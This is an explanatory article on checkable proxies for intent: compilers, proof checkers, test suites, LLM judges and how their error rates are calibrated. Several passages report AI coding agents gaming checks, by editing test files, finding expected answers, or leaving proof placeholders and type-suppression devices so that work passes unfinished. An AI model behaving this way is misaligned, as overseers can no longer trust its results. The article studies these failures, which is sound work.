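# Checkable proxies for human intent: compilers, test suites and judges, and how they are calibrated

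## What it means for a check to stand in for intent

A checkable proxy for human intent is a procedure that a computer can run on a piece of work, and whose verdict people accept in place of a direct answer about whether the work does what they wanted. One example is a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. A language model can also serve as a proxy when prompted to grade the work. Many papers call all of these verifiers.

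Software testers have studied such checks since the 1970s. They matter more now because people read less of the code they use. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes developers who say what they want in ordinary language and accept the generated program with little or no review, which leaves the check as the main safeguard. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, holds that every verifier anyone can build is only a proxy for intent.

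### From a request to a verdict

Lahiri gives the example of someone asking a model for a program with the words "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". The program could keep one copy of each number, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could remove every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Suppose the person means the second. That intent exists only in the person's head, because the specification, the written statement of the task, fits both readings. Lahiri reports that a typical language model answers with a one-line program that keeps one copy of each number.

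Suppose the proxy is a test with the input [1, 2, 3]. Programs written on either reading return the list unchanged, so both pass. A test with the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and the expected output [1, 3, 4] distinguishes the two readings, but a program that merely deletes every 2 also passes, as does one that always returns [1, 3, 4].

Lahiri's stronger check is a postcondition, a condition that must hold between input and output on every run. Each number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and each number that occurs exactly once in the input must appear in the result. When run on a few more lists, this check catches both of the shortcut programs. It still accepts [4, 3, 1], which has lost the original order, and [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate, because it doesn't check order or count copies in the result. The second result is plainly wrong. Whether the first is wrong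 depends on what the person wanted, so only that person can settle it.

The verdict loses even more information because it is a single bit. A fail looks the same whether the program implemented the wrong interpretation, crashed, or used a function name the test did not expect. A pass doesn't show which inputs were left untested.

A passing test is weaker evidence of intent when one model writes both the program and the test. If the model misreads "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy", it writes a test that expects [1, 2, 3, 4], and the test passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) treats this as a common-cause failure, in which program and test agree because both come from the same misreading. The paper divides the distance between what a person wants and what happens in production into four gaps: between the requirement and the specification, between the specification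 and the program, between the visible tests and the specification, and between the assumed environment and the real one. Verification against the specification can close only the gap between specification and program. Keeping some tests hidden from the builder addresses the gap between tests and specification. The remaining two need human approval and evidence from actual use.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reaches the same limit in formal verification. Nobody can formally guarantee that a program does what its user intended while that intention exists only in the user's mind and an imperfectly worded prompt. A proof can only show that the program meets a formal specification, and somebody still has to judge whether that specification matches what the user intended.

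The Qwen Team builds training tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The original programmer may have relied on conversations, project habits and the maintainers' expectations, which are missing from the extracted instruction. The team found instructions of only a few words, references to private Slack discussions, and tests that expected misspelled output and would therefore fail a program that spelled the word correctly.

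### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct software behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and software engineers call the difficulty of obtaining one the test oracle problem. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) deals with programs that are easy to run but for which nobody has a practical way of deciding whether the output is correct.

The survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle D that maps a record of inputs and observed responses to true or false, and may give no verdict for some records. Barr and colleagues compare D with a "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right answer but which they say nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) implies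 D(a)). Lahiri swaps the two terms when writing about specifications, calling a specification sound if it rejects no valid program and complete if it rejects the invalid ones. The plainer terms "false accept" (a wrong output that passes) and "false reject" (a right output that fails) avoid the confusion.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how they determine what a program should do. Of these, 317 used a specification, and 245 derived the correct behaviour from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between outputs. Another 76 used implicit oracles, which detect faults that are obvious in almost any program, such as a crash. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person must judge the behaviour, and they aimed to reduce that person's effort.

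The program for removing duplicates shows how much these sources differ in what they can detect. An implicit oracle catches only a crash. A derived one might shuffle the input list and confirm that the same set of numbers comes back, but programs written for either reading pass this sensible test. Only a specification that states the intended reading, or a person who knows it, can tell the two apart. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, therefore uses a looser definition: an oracle is a tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed, and it sometimes points to the wrong decision.

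### What people do with a verdict

The consequences of a wrong verdict depend on how the verdict is used. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the uses of verdicts as reward signals in training, guidance for search while a model works, and evaluation and auditing after deployment. In the simplest kind of search, a model produces many candidate answers and the check picks one. Evaluation includes scoring benchmarks and deciding whether to release software.

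In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for a method that replaces the reward model with a verification function. The function gives a fixed reward to answers it finds correct and 0 to all others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists unit tests for code (tests of single functions or small parts) and exact matching of answers in mathematics as typical verification functions. "Verifiable" here means that a program can compute the reward. If the test for "remove duplicates" is based on the wrong reading of the request, RLVR trains the model towards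 that reading.

Researchers often use the same check to train a model and to evaluate it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same verifiers to compute rewards during training and to assess correctness afterwards. They include exact string matching, a tool that compares mathematical expressions, execution against test cases, and a small language model that answers YES or NO. This is convenient, but an error in the shared check can shape the model and then go undetected in the evaluation. As a partial safeguard, the paper also uses two judges from other model families to regrade the model's answers on unfamiliar kinds of question.

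### Four outcomes and the base rate

A candidate is either right or wrong, and the check either passes or fails it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate programs are right, and the check passes 95% of the right ones (its true-accept rate, 0.95) and 10% of the wrong ones (its false-accept rate, 0.10).

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 285 | 15 (false rejects) | 300 |
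| Wrong programs | 70 (false accepts) | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 355 | 645 | 1,000 |

Of the 355 programs that pass, 70 are wrong. The check's precision, the share of passing programs that are right, is 285/355, or about 80%. Treating the pass rate as the success rate would give 35.5%, when the true rate is 30%.

If the same check is given 1,000 candidates of which only 50 are right, it passes on average 47.5 of the right ones (95%) and 95 of the 950 wrong ones (10%). Precision falls to 47.5/142.5, or one third, so two of every three programs that pass are wrong. The pass rate is about 14%, nearly three times the true success rate of 5%.

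The check is the same in both cases. What changed is the base rate, the share of candidates that are right before anyone checks them. With π for the base rate, T for the true-accept rate and F for the false-accept rate,

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

A pass multiplies the odds that a program is right by T/F, the true-accept rate divided by the false-accept rate, which here is 9.5. That raises odds of 3 to 7 to about 4 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 only to 1 to 2. To get back to 80% precision at the lower base rate, the false-accept rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.25%. Few candidates are right on hard tasks, so a candidate that passes a given check is less likely to be right there than on easier tasks.

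Youden's index J, the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, is 0.85 in both cases. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Because J does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for describing a check but not for judging how far to trust a particular pass.

The example simplifies by holding the two rates fixed while the candidates change. A test suite that rejects programs that crash may pass many that are wrong only on rare inputs, and a stronger model may produce fewer programs that crash and more that fail only on rare inputs. For language models as judges, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats differences in J between the evaluated models as the key risk when several models share one set of measured error rates.

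### How a check goes wrong

The table counts errors but doesn't give their causes. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers run reinforcement learning in practice, distinguishes three: the check may not run properly, its conditions may not match the task, or the system under test may interfere with it.

Sion and April's experiment included a check that did not run properly. Independent language models wrote tests for three small services, and the researchers counted 323 of these tests as invalid because they failed even on a reference program. Of these, 282 were invalid because the software for running the tests called every test function without arguments. Every finished program in the study was correct, yet under one experimental condition the raw test results would have blocked release in 14 of 15 runs. After the researchers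 repaired the defect, the number fell to 8. A model that had built one of the programs had attributed the failures to the test code and left its program unchanged. A "fail" verdict could mean either that a program did something wrong or that a test did not run properly, and Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the two separately.

When the conditions do not match the task, the check runs correctly but gives the wrong answer, as with the test on [1, 2, 3]. A test can leave out a requirement or add one that nobody asked for, and the usual sanity check can miss both errors. The Qwen Team requires each test script to fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. This catches scripts that do not work, but the team notes that it does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction.

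Interference can occur when the system under test has access to the checking machinery, for instance when a coding agent has permission to edit the test files or can find the expected answers. The result is a false accept. A better specification doesn't prevent this, because the agent bypasses the conditions rather than exploiting a gap in them. Zhang and colleagues point instead to restrictions on file and network access. The Qwen Team counts this behaviour as reward hacking, its term for passing the tests without solving the task. It treats reward hacking as a special kind of false positive because the agent actively exploits an opening, whereas ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests.

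### Three qualities that rarely come together

The Qwen Team describes a good verification signal by three qualities. Scalability is whether people can produce the signal with few enough resources to use it in training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's true intent it reflects. Robustness is whether its judgments stay accurate on varied and adversarial inputs, and when a model is learning to satisfy it. In terms of the four outcomes, faithfulness roughly means low error rates on ordinary work, and robustness roughly means that those rates stay low once a model is optimising against the check.

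The team claims that most existing approaches achieve only two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and relatively robust, but they check only a small part of intent. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a model can exploit them as it grows stronger. Expert human review is faithful and robust, but too slow and expensive to scale.

This characterisation is useful, but the team does not measure the three kinds of check on a common scale. The qualifier "relatively" also matters for unit tests. In the team's experiments on three versions of a coding benchmark, the rate of tasks resolved through hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% after the team added a quality filter and monitored the agents' behaviour. Robustness in that case came at least as much from the filter and monitoring as from the tests.

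### Two senses of calibration

Broadly, calibration means finding out how a check's verdicts differ from the truth and correcting for the difference. Since the ground truth is unavailable, people use reference labels, which are trusted verdicts, usually from careful human review or a much stronger check. Calibration also has two more specific senses, and papers on judges and verifiers use both.

For a pass/fail check, calibration means knowing its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them on a calibration dataset and uses them to correct the raw pass rate. In the example above, if we know both rates, we can subtract the false-accept rate from the pass rate and divide by J to get the true share of right programs: (0.355 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.30. This corrects the overall rate but does not identify which 70 of the 355 programs that passed are wrong.

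A check that gives a score is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) requires confidence to represent a true probability, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a smaller example in which a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven answers are right, but not if only four are.

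A check can be perfectly calibrated in this second sense and still not help anyone choose between programs. This happens if it gives all 1,000 programs a score of 0.3, since 30% of them are right.

A change in the base rate also affects the two senses differently. Suppose the pass/fail check is turned into a score, with 0.80 for a pass and 0.02 for a fail (15 of the 645 failed programs are right). Those scores match the frequencies in the first batch. In the batch with only 50 right programs, a pass should score 0.33, so the old scores are badly off even though the two error rates are unchanged. Known error rates therefore carry over to a new batch more easily than scores do, if the new right and wrong programs resemble the old ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that if they do not, the corrected figure can be biased in a way that the paper's diagnostics would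 not detect.

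## Compilers, type checkers and proof checkers

Compilers, type checkers and proof checkers examine the text of a program or proof without running it on examples. A pass therefore holds for every input the program could receive, but only for the properties the checker's rules cover. An ordinary compiler's rules usually cover little of what the task requires.

### What a compiler establishes

Suppose someone wants the largest divisor of a positive whole number n that is smaller than n, so that 15 gives 5. Here is an attempt in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds:

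```typescript
function largestDivisor(n: number): number {
  for (let i = n; i > 0; i--) {
    if (n % i === 0) return i;
  }
  return 1;
}
```

The compiler first checks syntax and would stop at a missing brace. It then links each name to a declaration, so `m % i` would fail because the code never declares `m`. Next it checks types, which determine the operations a value allows. Here it confirms that `n` and `i` are numbers, that `%` (the remainder after division) works on numbers, and that every path through the function returns a number.

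*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) gives examples of type errors that models make. In one, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a correct loop but left out the final `return`, so the function could finish without returning anything. In another, Gemma 2 2B translated a Python program into TypeScript and kept a call to `split` with no argument, which Python allows but TypeScript does not.

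Some compilers check more than others. Rust's compiler, for example, enforces a rule that every value has one owner at a time. If a program moves a list to a second variable and then reads it through the first, the compiler rejects the program. This prevents errors in which one part of a program uses memory that another part has already freed.

The function above passes all of TypeScript's checks, but it is wrong. The loop starts at `n` instead of `n - 1`, and since every number divides itself, the function returns 15 for 15. The type checker accepts either starting value because both are numbers. It would also accept `return -7` as the last line.

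Static analysers are separate tools that look for likely defects in programs that the language permits. They track values along the paths through the code and can report that a divisor may be zero, that a file may stay open, or that text typed by a user reaches a database command unfiltered. No tool can decide such questions for all programs, so analysers miss some defects and raise some false alarms. None would normally flag the loop above, because nothing in the code specifies that the divisor must be smaller than n.

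Other faults fall under no general rule. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) describes asking a coding agent to make some additions to LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers. The agent made them but also built an elaborate system for coordinating parallel threads, although LLVM runs in a single thread. Regehr knows of no easy way to automate the kind of judgment needed to catch this.

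### How many wrong programs a compiler catches

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had six open models attempt 159 short TypeScript tasks ten times each. They recorded how many programs compiled and how many passed all the tests. A program that does not compile cannot pass, so these two counts also give the share of failing programs that the compiler caught (fourth column).

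| Model | Compiles | Passes all tests | Failing programs caught by the compiler | Passes all tests under type constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% | 35.7% | 13% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.6% | 58.4% | 18% | 50.5% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% | 50.3% | 15% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98.3% | 70.4% | 6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3% | 74.8% | 7% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% | 82.3% | 11% | 72.3% |

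If a program counts as correct when it passes the tests, the compiler has no false rejects here and a false-accept rate between 82% and 94%, so Youden's index equals the fourth column, 0.06 to 0.18. For Gemma 2 27B, learning that a program compiles raises the probability that it is correct from 70.4% to 71.6%.

In the earlier paper on type-constrained generation, which used the same six models, the compiler caught a larger share of failing programs. Pooled over the models, the share was about 18% on HumanEval, the source of the 159 tasks, and about 27% on MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises. More randomness in sampling may explain part of the difference. When Biagiola and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes output more varied, Gemma 2 2B's compile rate fell to 83.3% and the compiler's share of its failures rose to 23%.

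Most of the errors the compiler caught were type-related. In the earlier paper, syntax errors made up only 9.0% of compile failures on HumanEval and 4.9% on MBPP.

These models are all old now, and newer ones should make fewer such errors on short TypeScript tasks. Compilers catch more errors in stricter languages. The 2025 paper cites compile-error rates on difficult Rust tasks of 18% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 39% for DeepSeek R1, though both models have also long been superseded.

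### Giving the verdict to the model

A compiler's error message identifies the error and its location, which makes it more useful to a model than a result that only reports failure. The simplest way to use the message is to return it to the model and ask for a correction. In the 2025 experiments, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, repaired only 33.5% of the non-compiling HumanEval programs and 25.8% of the MBPP ones this way.

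Another method, type-constrained decoding, applies the rules while the model is writing. Each time the model proposes a token, a small piece of text, a checker determines whether the text so far could still become a well-typed program. If it could not, the checker discards the token and the model tries another. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* reports that when models wrote programs from scratch, this method cut compile errors by more than half and raised the number of correct programs by 3.5% compared with ordinary generation.

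Biagiola and colleagues found the opposite. As the last column of the table shows, constraints lowered the pass rate of every model at that temperature, and Qwen2.5 32B lost ten percentage points. They trace the loss to valid programs that the checker wrongly blocks. For example, TypeScript lets a function call another function that appears further down the file, but the checker blocks such calls. The model then has to continue with code it would rarely write, and it often rambles until it runs out of time or tokens.

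The design of the earlier experiment probably explains much of the disagreement. It kept every program that compiled without constraints and applied them only when retrying the ones that failed, so the checker could not spoil a program that was already right. This approximated a checker that supports all of TypeScript, which nobody had built. Biagiola and colleagues also saw gains when their syntax checker covered its whole language, from 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. With incomplete versions of the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97%. Wrongly rejecting valid code during generation can do more damage than wrongly rejecting a finished program, because it can derail all the code that follows.

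### Passing without doing the work

A type checker only compares what the code declares with how the code uses it, so a program that does almost nothing can pass. `largestDivisor` would compile if its whole body were `throw new Error("not implemented")`, because a function that never returns cannot return the wrong type. A cast makes the compiler treat a value as a different type, so TypeScript accepts `return "five" as any` in a function declared to return a number. The comment `// @ts-ignore` suppresses any error on the next line.

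These devices have legitimate uses, for instance when data arrives from outside the program and the programmer knows more about it than the compiler can infer. A project can forbid or count them, with some loss of convenience. A clean compile is much weaker evidence when the agent was free to add them.

Regehr suggests pairing checks so that a trivial solution to one fails the other. His example comes from compilers that track which bits of a number can be determined in advance. For each operation, such as addition, the compiler needs a "transfer function" that works out the known bits of the result. The function is sound if every bit it reports as known is correct, and precise if it reports as many bits as possible. A function that reports no bits is trivially sound, and precision is easy to reach if soundness doesn't matter. Regehr gave OpenAI's Codex agent one tool that verified soundness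 and another that measured precision, and the results were better than any he had seen in LLVM or in his own group's work. He set no limit on code size, and the functions were large.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof checkers extend type checking to richer claims. In Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. A person or an AI system can find the proof by any means, including guesswork. Lean then passes the proof to its kernel, a small program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel is correct, a mistake in the search cannot lead Lean to accept a false theorem.

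Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. Its users have to trust the translation and the solver as well.

*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) shows how a kernel-checked proof can help mathematicians find an error they missed. ChatGPT had drafted a proof that relied on a mapping never sending two different inputs to the same output, but the mapping sometimes did. The mathematicians noticed the gap only after Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, had finished a formal proof in Lean. When they translated it back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the mapping with one that worked.

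A Lean author can write `sorry` as a stub where a proof belongs, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) examines a partial proof of a hard olympiad problem, which requires distinguishing fully verified results from those that Lean accepts only because of `sorry`.

Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leave placeholders in *VeriBench*, which gave AI systems Python programs and asked for Lean versions with tests, theorems and proofs. Lean's type checker accepts files even with placeholders in place of proofs, and it passed every file from Codex and from Anthropic's Claude Code. On average, though, Codex had proved only 23.7% of the theorems it stated without a placeholder, and Claude Code only 11.4%.

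### Specifications that are too weak or empty

Once the kernel has accepted a proof with no placeholders and no added assumptions, the remaining risk lies in the statement. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the result be in order. This Lean program meets it:

```lean
def mySort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (l : List Nat) :
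    (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that no number in the program's output is greater than a later one. The program returns an empty list for every input, and an empty list is sorted, so the proof takes one step.

Requiring the result to have the same length as the input rules out this solution but still allows a list of zeros. If the specification also requires the same set of numbers, it still accepts [1, 2, 2] for the input [2, 1, 1], because that list is in order, has three entries and contains only 1 and 2. The specification must also require each number to occur as often in the result as in the input.

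A specification can also hold vacuously, because its conditions rule out every input. Suppose the sorting program only has to handle non-empty lists without repeated numbers. The author requires the list to be non-empty and the entry at position i to differ from the entry at position j, for all i and j, without requiring i and j to be different. No entry differs from itself, so no list meets the condition, and every program satisfies the specification. The verifier reports success, and the proof is logically correct. Trying the condition on a single list the program should handle, such as [3, 1, 2], would reveal the mistake.

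### Testing the specification

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of trial systematic. The researchers took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and asked models to write a Verus specification for each. A specification had a condition on the input and a condition linking input to output. Verus specifications are logical formulas that do not normally run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles them into ordinary Rust functions. They could then test whether a specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

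In their worked example, a program must return the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. One faulty specification requires the list to be strictly increasing, which excludes valid lists with repeated numbers. Another doesn't require the list to be sorted, so a correct program may fail to verify because its proof cannot use the order. A third omits the −1 case and therefore rejects a correct answer. A fourth accepts any position holding the number, so a program that doesn't return the leftmost one can still verify.

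Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. These helped greatly in finding specifications that accept too much. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 76.6% of the problems when the tests covered only valid inputs and correct outputs. When the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and incorrect outputs, the figure fell to 57.8%. The best of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 77.8%.

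GPT-5.3-Codex produced 527 specifications that compiled, but tests showed errors in 191 of them, more than a third. In one problem, the model had to specify pairs of numbers whose only common divisor is 1. Its specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

The researchers then had the same model judge the 527 specifications. It accepted 49 of the 191 that the tests had rejected, and it rejected 26 of the 336 that the tests had accepted. Measured against the tests, its true-accept rate was 92%, its false-accept rate was 26% and its Youden's index was 0.67. The model was judging its own work, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. A finite set of tests can also miss errors, so some of the 26 apparent false rejects may have been faulty specifications.

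GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong specifications for 187 problems where its ability to write a Python program could also be tested. It wrote a working program for 153 of them, so failure to understand the task does not explain most of the errors. Writing down exactly which answers are acceptable appears to be a separate skill from producing an acceptable answer.

*VeriBench* supports the same conclusion, though with a weaker measure. A language model rated how closely the theorems in each Lean file matched those that human curators had prepared for the same program. On a scale from 0 to 1, Codex averaged 0.102 and Claude Code 0.098. Because the ratings measure similarity, an agent gets little credit for proving a true and useful theorem that is missing from the curated file. The evidence for the judge's accuracy is also indirect. It comes from a different model, whose ratings correlated with human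 ratings at 0.61, but at only about 0.38 when compared by rank.

A comparison between two uses of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is more informative than the benchmark's low averages. In one, the model ran in Claude Code and could see Lean's error messages as it worked. In the other, Miranda and colleagues called it once per task, with an example file but no feedback. Without feedback, 31% of files type-checked and the match with the curated theorems was 0.105. With feedback, 100% type-checked, but the match was 0.098. The example file makes the comparison uneven, but the result is what one would expect if the feedback doesn't show whether the theorems are the right ones.

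### When the mathematical statement is wrong

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate open questions into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of such translations, uses the term "misformalisation" for a formal statement that does not capture the intended one. The error can come from mistranslating a clear statement, from details missing in the original, or from an original that does not say what its author meant.

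Erdős Problem 978, one of many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, took several attempts to state. Part of it asks whether, for certain polynomials f of degree k, infinitely many whole numbers n make f(n) "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n). If k is 3, the power is 1, so no prime may divide f(n), which must then be 1 or −1. A polynomial takes those values only finitely often, so the answer is an easy "no" that doesn't help with the question Erdős had in mind. The revised statement requires k to be greater than 3 and adds further conditions, including one that stops a fixed prime power from dividing every value of f.

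Automatic provers are likely to find loopholes like this, so the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* periodically run AI systems on the collection. A run either solves a problem or exposes a faulty statement, which the maintainers then revise. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, machine-checked evidence of a defect in the benchmark also goes back to its curators.

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle of Erdős Problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the wording on the website that collects these problems was vague at the time. Aristotle had settled one version of the question, but it was unclear at first whether Erdős had intended that version. The write-up now describes the problem as fully resolved. The question was ambiguous rather than mistranslated, but the kernel could not resolve the ambiguity because its result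 for the formal statement would have been the same under either reading.

The risk grows when the machine also writes the formal statement. For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), mathematicians gave the system AxiomProver a description in ordinary language and a one-line instruction to state and prove the conjecture in Lean. It returned one file with the formal statement and another with the proof. Lean can check the proof, but someone who knows the mathematics has to read the statement to check that it matches the conjecture.

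### Judging the statement and leaving the proof to the machine

Miranda (2026), also the lead author of *VeriBench*, argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that people turn to AI judges for long proofs because they cannot check every line themselves. Once a proof is formal, the kernel checks every line, without the blind spots of a language model. Miranda therefore recommends that people and AI judges focus on whether the theorem is the one that people meant, by examining its statement, definitions and assumptions.

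Proof search has improved fast enough to make the proposal practical for some work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models finished specifications and asked them for programs with proofs that the programs met those specifications. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, another language built for verification. On an older task, in which the Dafny program already exists and the models write only the proof, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

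Errors in unchecked AI mathematics are another reason to want a kernel. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on Erdős problems, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". The paper holds that a complete Lean proof solves this problem. Lean would reject the invalid arguments, but it would still accept a valid proof of an unintended statement.

The recommendation works best when the statement is short and its terms are familiar. *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*, a guide to the verification language F\*, has an agent prove that reversing a list twice returns the original list. A function that returns every list unchanged also has this property, so a reader who approves the theorem must also inspect the definition of "reverse" to make sure the agent has not altered it. The guide suggests proving a concrete case, that [1, 2, 3] reverses to [3,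 2, 1], and making the tool treat any unproved assumption as an error. For a large program, the definitions behind a one-line theorem can run to many pages.

A proof also applies only to the formal object. *VeriBench* asks for Lean models of Python programs and points out that a proof about the model does not certify the Python code, which may behave differently. Somebody has to check that the two match by other means, such as running both on the same inputs.

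Much of what people want from software is never stated formally. The F\* guide describes agents changing an existing project through 253 commits (recorded sets of edits) across hundreds of files. Human experts had written the requirements as types, which, according to the guide, kept the result correct. The reviewers still had to measure how fast the code ran, because the types did not specify speed.

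## Test suites

Tests can check behaviour that nobody has specified formally. TypeScript's compiler accepted a `largestDivisor` function that returned 15 for 15, and a single test with input 15 and expected output 5 catches the mistake. But a pass covers only the inputs that the tests try, while a type checker's verdict covers all inputs of the declared type.

### How a suite reaches a verdict

A test sets up an input, calls the program and makes an assertion, a statement that raises an error if the result differs from what was expected. A test runner executes all the tests in the suite and reports which passed. The suite usually passes only if every required test passes.

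A test suite for a repair to existing software has to check both that the repair works and that it broke nothing else. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved GitHub issues in 12 Python projects, has separate tests for each, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the original programmer's fix is in place. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, so if one fails on new code, the new code has broken something unrelated. For `largestDivisor`, the test that checks for 5 when the input is 15 is a fail-to-pass test, and a test of some other function in the same file would be a pass-to-pass test.

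The AI agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. When the agent finishes, a grading program adds the hidden tests to the project, runs them and reads the results from the printed output. The agent's patch (its set of edits) counts as correct only if all the listed tests pass.

Each of these steps can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. On 47 tasks, the code that read the printed output assigned tests to the wrong file and lost some failures. In 44 runs, the grading program couldn't insert the hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed.

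### Fixed examples, properties and reference programs

Fixed examples are the simplest tests. For `largestDivisor`, they might check that the function returns 5 for 15 and 1 for 7. The person who made the request can confirm each example at a glance, but each covers only one input.

A property-based test states a condition that every result must meet, and a tool generates the inputs, often at random. For a function that returns the largest divisor of n below n, the condition might be that for any n above 1, the result is a whole number from 1 to n − 1 that divides n. A program that always returns 1 passes this test, so the property must also require that no larger number below n divides n. Writing a property is much like writing a formal specification, and people can make the same mistakes in both. Unlike a formal proof, the test covers only the sampled inputs and proves nothing about the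 rest.

Testers can also compare the program with a reference, a trusted program that does the same job. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes several systems that do this. LiveCodeBench pairs each programming-contest problem with a reference solution and an input generator, which together can produce new tests. R2E runs a candidate function against the original inside its GitHub project. Syzygy, which translated Google's Zopfli compression library from C into Rust, compared the two versions on a million inputs.

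Comparing a program's output with that of a trusted reference version works well for translations and for rewrites meant to make a program faster, because the reference already exists, but a new feature usually has none. The comparison also turns the reference's mistakes and incidental choices into requirements. If the reference happens to list its results in alphabetical order, a correct program that lists them in another order fails.

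### What coverage leaves out

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, since the tests cannot have checked a line that never ran. Full coverage is much less informative. Here is a faster version of `largestDivisor`:

```typescript
function largestDivisor(n: number): number {
  for (let i = 2; i * i < n; i++) {
    if (n % i === 0) return n / i;
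  }
  return 1;
}
```

The function looks for the smallest divisor above 1 and divides n by it. If n is not prime, that divisor is at most the square root of n, so the loop can stop there. The tests for 15 and 7 run every line and make each condition both true and false at least once. Both tests pass, but the loop condition should be `i * i <= n`. For 9, the loop stops before it tries 3, so the function returns 1 instead of 3. It fails the same way on 4, 25, 49 and every other square of a prime.

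Random inputs may not help much. Only 11 numbers between 2 and 1,000 trigger the fault, so a property-based test with 100 random inputs from that range misses it about one time in three. If the range goes up to a million, the test has less than a 2% chance of finding it. A tester who thinks to include a few perfect squares would find it almost immediately.

Coverage also doesn't show whether the tests checked any results. Tests that called the function and ignored its answers would still reach 100% coverage. Sion and April cite Inozemtseva and Holmes, who controlled for suite size and found no strong correlation between coverage and how well a suite finds faults. A more direct measure is to plant faults in a program and count how many the tests catch.

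### A false accept and a false reject

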